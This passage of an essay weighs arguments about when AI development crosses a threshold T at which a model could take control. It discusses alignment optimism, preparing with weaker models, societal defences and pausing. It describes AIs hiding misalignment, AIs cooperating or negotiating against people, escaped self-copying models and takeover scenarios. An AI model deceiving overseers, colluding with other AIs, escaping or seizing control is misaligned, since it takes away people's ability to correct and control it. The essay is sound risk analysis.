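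Yudkowsky's essay gives an example of people who learned a lot and still failed. NASA designed the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio, and it worked on Mars for six years. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect its failing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact. AI developers who expect to repair failures as they go likewise depend on their repair tools continuing to work, and those tools increasingly include other AI models.

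Such examples prove that useful experience may fall short, but not how likely this is for AI developers. A commenter under the essay argued that the two sides must disagree about how much experience carries over, and that the essay doesn't establish the amount. Marks agreed. Another commenter defended the essay by comparing the optimists to an artist who is asked whether selling paintings will cover the rent and answers that selling paintings brings in money. Both comments are fair. Yudkowsky has a good answer to anyone who says that practice guarantees success, but a much weaker answer to Collier, who says only that gradual progress gives people a strong reason to think they might be fine.

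### Whether progress has to jump

William MacAskill, the co-author of *Risk-Averse AIs*, reviewed the same book and thought it skipped the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. In his picture, people first align an AI slightly below human level, then work with that AI to align the next one, and with both to align the one after. He disagrees with Yudkowsky's argument that, because there is still only one first attempt, a gradual rise in capability has little or no value.

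Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied with the example of a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The ruler can predict exactly how large the army will be in 100 days, but he doesn't know how many soldiers a coup needs, and the general's loyalty with 50 soldiers is weak evidence of his loyalty with 5,000. Bensinger argued that knowing an AI trend will continue for a few more years likewise doesn't help much if nobody knows where on the curve the important practical abilities appear.

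MacAskill replied that anyone who thinks current work is merely insufficient has to explain why they are so confident it will stay that way, even with help from AI and any extra time people gain. Bensinger thought that humans and weaker AIs would make almost no progress on alignment in a race, because they would mislead themselves with shallow fixes. Neither offered a measurement that could settle the disagreement.

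The general has the better argument about whether a threshold exists, since steady growth can cross one. But smoothness affects how large each step is, and therefore how well lessons carry over from one step to the next. MacAskill's own best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years' progress in a single year. If that happened and companies kept releasing models at the same rate, each step would be about four times as large as before. In the example above, the expected payoff from building would fall from 0.8 to −2.2, even though the curve never jumped. So optimists of this kind need steps to stay small compared with what researchers can learn between them, rather than the absence of a discontinuity in the strict sense.

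### Preparing with weaker models

Marks puts more weight on what people do before the dangerous models arrive, and thinks preparing with weaker AIs can substantially reduce the chance of catastrophe. He also complains that Yudkowsky often explains how some of this work could fail without engaging with the best reasons to think it will succeed.

Christiano argued much of this case in 2022. He expected AI to generate ideas, find problems in them and suggest changes well before it could double the pace of AI research. He thought that by the time it could double that pace, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. He also answered the worry that AIs might hide their misconduct and so conceal every other problem. He argued that researchers can study deception in advance and, if they solve it, can see the other problems.

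He did not think any of this would happen automatically. People usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, but companies can sell valuable AI products without solving alignment. He concluded that this made the institutional problem far harder but affected the scientific one less.

Preparation is worth starting wherever T is, but whether it is enough depends on how long people have before models reach T. Suppose that without any preparation, the first model above T would have a 40 per cent chance of taking control, and that each generation of weaker models lets researchers halve the risk. After three generations the risk is 5 per cent, and after six it is about 0.6 per cent. A developer who has to get it below 1 per cent succeeds if T is six generations away and fails if it is three away, though her research plan and capability forecasts could be the same in both cases.

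Some evidence since 2022 suggests there may be less time than Christiano hoped. He used to be the best-known advocate of a slow takeoff, by which he means that the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. According to a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, he now gives this only a 40 per cent chance. The heavily redacted METR study mentioned earlier suggests that AI may already have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, the point at which he expected AI to help greatly with alignment. Barak judged this year that alignment was still improving too slowly. Another commenter reads Anthropic's reports as showing that the company can justify less confidence than before that its models are aligned, because the models are gaining the abilities they would need to hide misalignment.

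None of this shows that preparation has failed, since the risk might have been much higher without it. But optimists who rely on preparation need research to keep pace with models, and a capability forecast predicts only the models' progress.

Many of them hope to hand most of the remaining work to AI. In the discussion of Shlegeris's review, a commenter who finds this plan only moderately crazy describes it as going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years, with AI assistance. If people do hand over alignment research, several events could count as the first critical try. The AIs doing the research might be able to take over if they all conspired, or they might honestly build a successor that can take over. A developer would then need to know about more than one threshold.

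### Keeping the world strong enough

Carlsmith wants people to ensure that no AI ever becomes able to take over alone. Strengthening society's defences raises T, so anyone pursuing this hope is trying to move the threshold instead of finding it.

Narayanan has a version of this hope too. He thinks people should assume that every model can escape and copy itself, and that safety should not depend on this being difficult. If weak models spread, society can build up a sort of immune system and improve it as models get stronger. He worries that some safety measures work perfectly until they fail, so that the first escaped model people face is already very powerful. This worry is in tension with the strict access limits that *The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends. Those limits raise T for now, but they may also postpone the small failures that defenders would learn from.

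Defenders can tell whether they are keeping up without knowing where T is, by comparing how fast models improve with how fast defences raise T. Suppose T is now anywhere from one to ten levels above the best model, models rise by two levels a year, and better defences raise T by one level a year. The gap shrinks by one level a year, so models will reach T in one to ten years. If defences raised T by two levels a year, the gap would stay the same, and if they raised it by three, the gap would grow. A capability forecast gives the first rate. For the second, Narayanan would like more contests such as the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ended in 2016. In that contest, automated systems attacked and defended software against each other within seconds. He thinks regular contests could measure and improve the balance between attackers and defenders.

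But a growing gap can still be too small. If T is only one level away, a single four-level step crosses it, however much defences have improved on average. People who rely on strong defences therefore need at least a rough idea of how strong those defences must be.

Cotra also objected that if companies mainly use their best AI for internal research, the outside world may never see the weaker versions of the danger that were supposed to help it build immunity. She added that AIs misaligned in similar ways might cooperate against people, so defenders could not count on some AIs to restrain the others. Yudkowsky goes further and expects superintelligent AIs to negotiate a deal that suits them all better than preserving an orderly system for people's sake. His argument is strongest for AIs far above human ability, while Carlsmith's hope mainly concerns the period before AIs reach that level.

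### What the pessimists can conclude from not knowing

The same gap in knowledge also weakens the pessimists' case. If nobody knows where T is, nobody has shown that it is near. The next model might cross it, or it might be fifty models away, and ignorance alone is no reason to favour either possibility. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay adds that, in forecasters' experience, hardly anything is truly unique. On this view, anyone who says one future step will be crucially different from all the earlier ones needs a separate argument for it.

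A review in Lawfare lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. Someone who could answer all three would know a good deal about how dangerous it is to cross T, even though none of them is about T's exact position. Collier and Shlegeris both think Yudkowsky and Soares claim far too much certainty. Collier says she would have agreed with a book that argued for "an Unacceptably High Chance" of everyone dying, and Shlegeris would support demanding that AI developers keep the probability of extinction extremely low.

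Yudkowsky and Soares base their call to stop now on the claims that companies are trying to build AI that surpasses people, that nobody can align such an AI with anything like present methods, and that the failure would be permanent. They have said that their case does not rest on threshold effects. If all three claims are true, continuing to build AI leads to disaster whether T is one step away or twenty. A possible nearby threshold matters mainly for timing. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and two days to complete the journey, so waiting for the halfway point before paying attention would have been a mistake.

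People who reject the claim about alignment can still reach a similar conclusion in the value-of-information model if L is very large. A developer should build only when the hazard is smaller than B/L. If she thinks T is equally likely to be at any of the next *n* levels, a one-level step has a hazard of 1/*n*, so with B = 1 she should take it only if *n* is greater than L. That means more than 100 levels when L is 100, and more than a million when L is a million. When L is very large, she should therefore pause unless she can rule out with great confidence that T is near. Disagreements between optimists and pessimists about the distance to T matter less as L grows.

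But this calculation treats pausing as safe. MacAskill has put the chance of an AI takeover at 1 to 10 per cent, far above any acceptable hazard when the loss is a million times the benefit, yet he doesn't support an immediate worldwide halt. He thinks such a halt is extremely unlikely and could do harm if governments carried it out badly. If only the leading companies stopped, for example, others could catch up, and more companies would be competing once the pause ended.

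Let *p* be the chance that pausing leads to a loss as large as the one from building, and *h* the chance that building does. Building yields B − *h*L and pausing yields −*p*L, so a developer should build if

$$h < p + \frac{B}{L}$$

When L is enormous, B/L is almost zero and she is comparing one risk with another. The size of the loss then no longer favours pausing or makes forecasts worthless. If *p* is 20 per cent, she should take a one-level step, which has a hazard of 10 per cent, and refuse a four-level step, which has a hazard of 40 per cent. Without a forecast she pauses and accepts a 20 per cent chance of disaster. A perfect forecast lowers this to 15 per cent, because half the time she can take the safer small step instead. The forecast changes her decision whenever *p* is between about 10 and 40 per cent, even if the loss is everyone's life.

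Nobody has shown that *p* is anywhere near that high. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a pause is dangerous mostly because somebody else might keep building, which is why they call for a worldwide halt. Their argument for stopping is therefore much stronger for a halt that governments can enforce than for a single laboratory stopping while its rivals continue.

### What a pause would cost and when it would end

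Pausing also has economic costs. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier writes that more mainstream AI safety organisations think such policies could not be implemented and would wreck the global economy if they were. Harms finds this baffling, because eight such chips cost over 200,000 dollars, so few private owners would notice the limit, and people could keep using existing AI tools. He argues that people would miss out on gains from new models but would not become poorer than they are now. He also favours exceptions for medical AI, as long as it is properly overseen and not dangerously general.

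Harms is right that forgoing growth differs from causing a collapse, but the lost gains could still be large, especially if the next few models would have been safe. Narayanan worries more about politics. He thinks governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they imposed heavy restrictions over speculative risks whose probability nobody can estimate. He would much prefer rules requiring companies to disclose how they use AI internally, and Cotra wants those too.

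A halt that begins without anyone knowing T also needs a rule for ending. Waiting doesn't by itself reveal where T is, and developers can't learn from new models if they don't build any. Something else has to improve in the meantime, such as understanding of how AI systems work, alignment methods or defences. Yudkowsky's standard is that of competent engineers, who he says begin a dangerous project only when well-understood science already implies that the basic idea should work. An aerospace engineer would refuse to build a contagious virus that makes people immortal, however careful her procedures, because nobody has a good enough theory of what such a virus would be. Bensinger suggests waiting for a scientific consensus that the next step won't kill everyone.

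People could apply either standard without locating T, but they would still have to decide how much theory or agreement is enough. The optimists likewise have to decide how much must carry over from one model to the next. If L is a million and a one-level step has a 10 per cent chance of crossing T, they would need to be 99.999 per cent sure that their methods would hold, and it is hard to imagine a scientific consensus that could justify that much confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares might accept a very long halt as a result.

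People who want a halt may not be able to sustain one, though. In his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, which a commenter quotes under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, Yudkowsky warns that ever weaker groups will become able to build dangerous AI. He argues that if the powerful groups all hold back, they only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stop completely everywhere. People who want a halt therefore also need to predict how long it will last and whether alignment research will finish first.

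Governments could prepare the means to stop AI development before deciding whether to use them. Shlegeris considers the book's policy proposals poor, but he thinks the option to slow AI development later would be extremely valuable. Narayanan sees some value in such an option and asks what its drawbacks would be. Anyone who expects to see danger coming and stop in time should want this option, since even a perfect forecast and a known threshold would be of little use without a way to stop.
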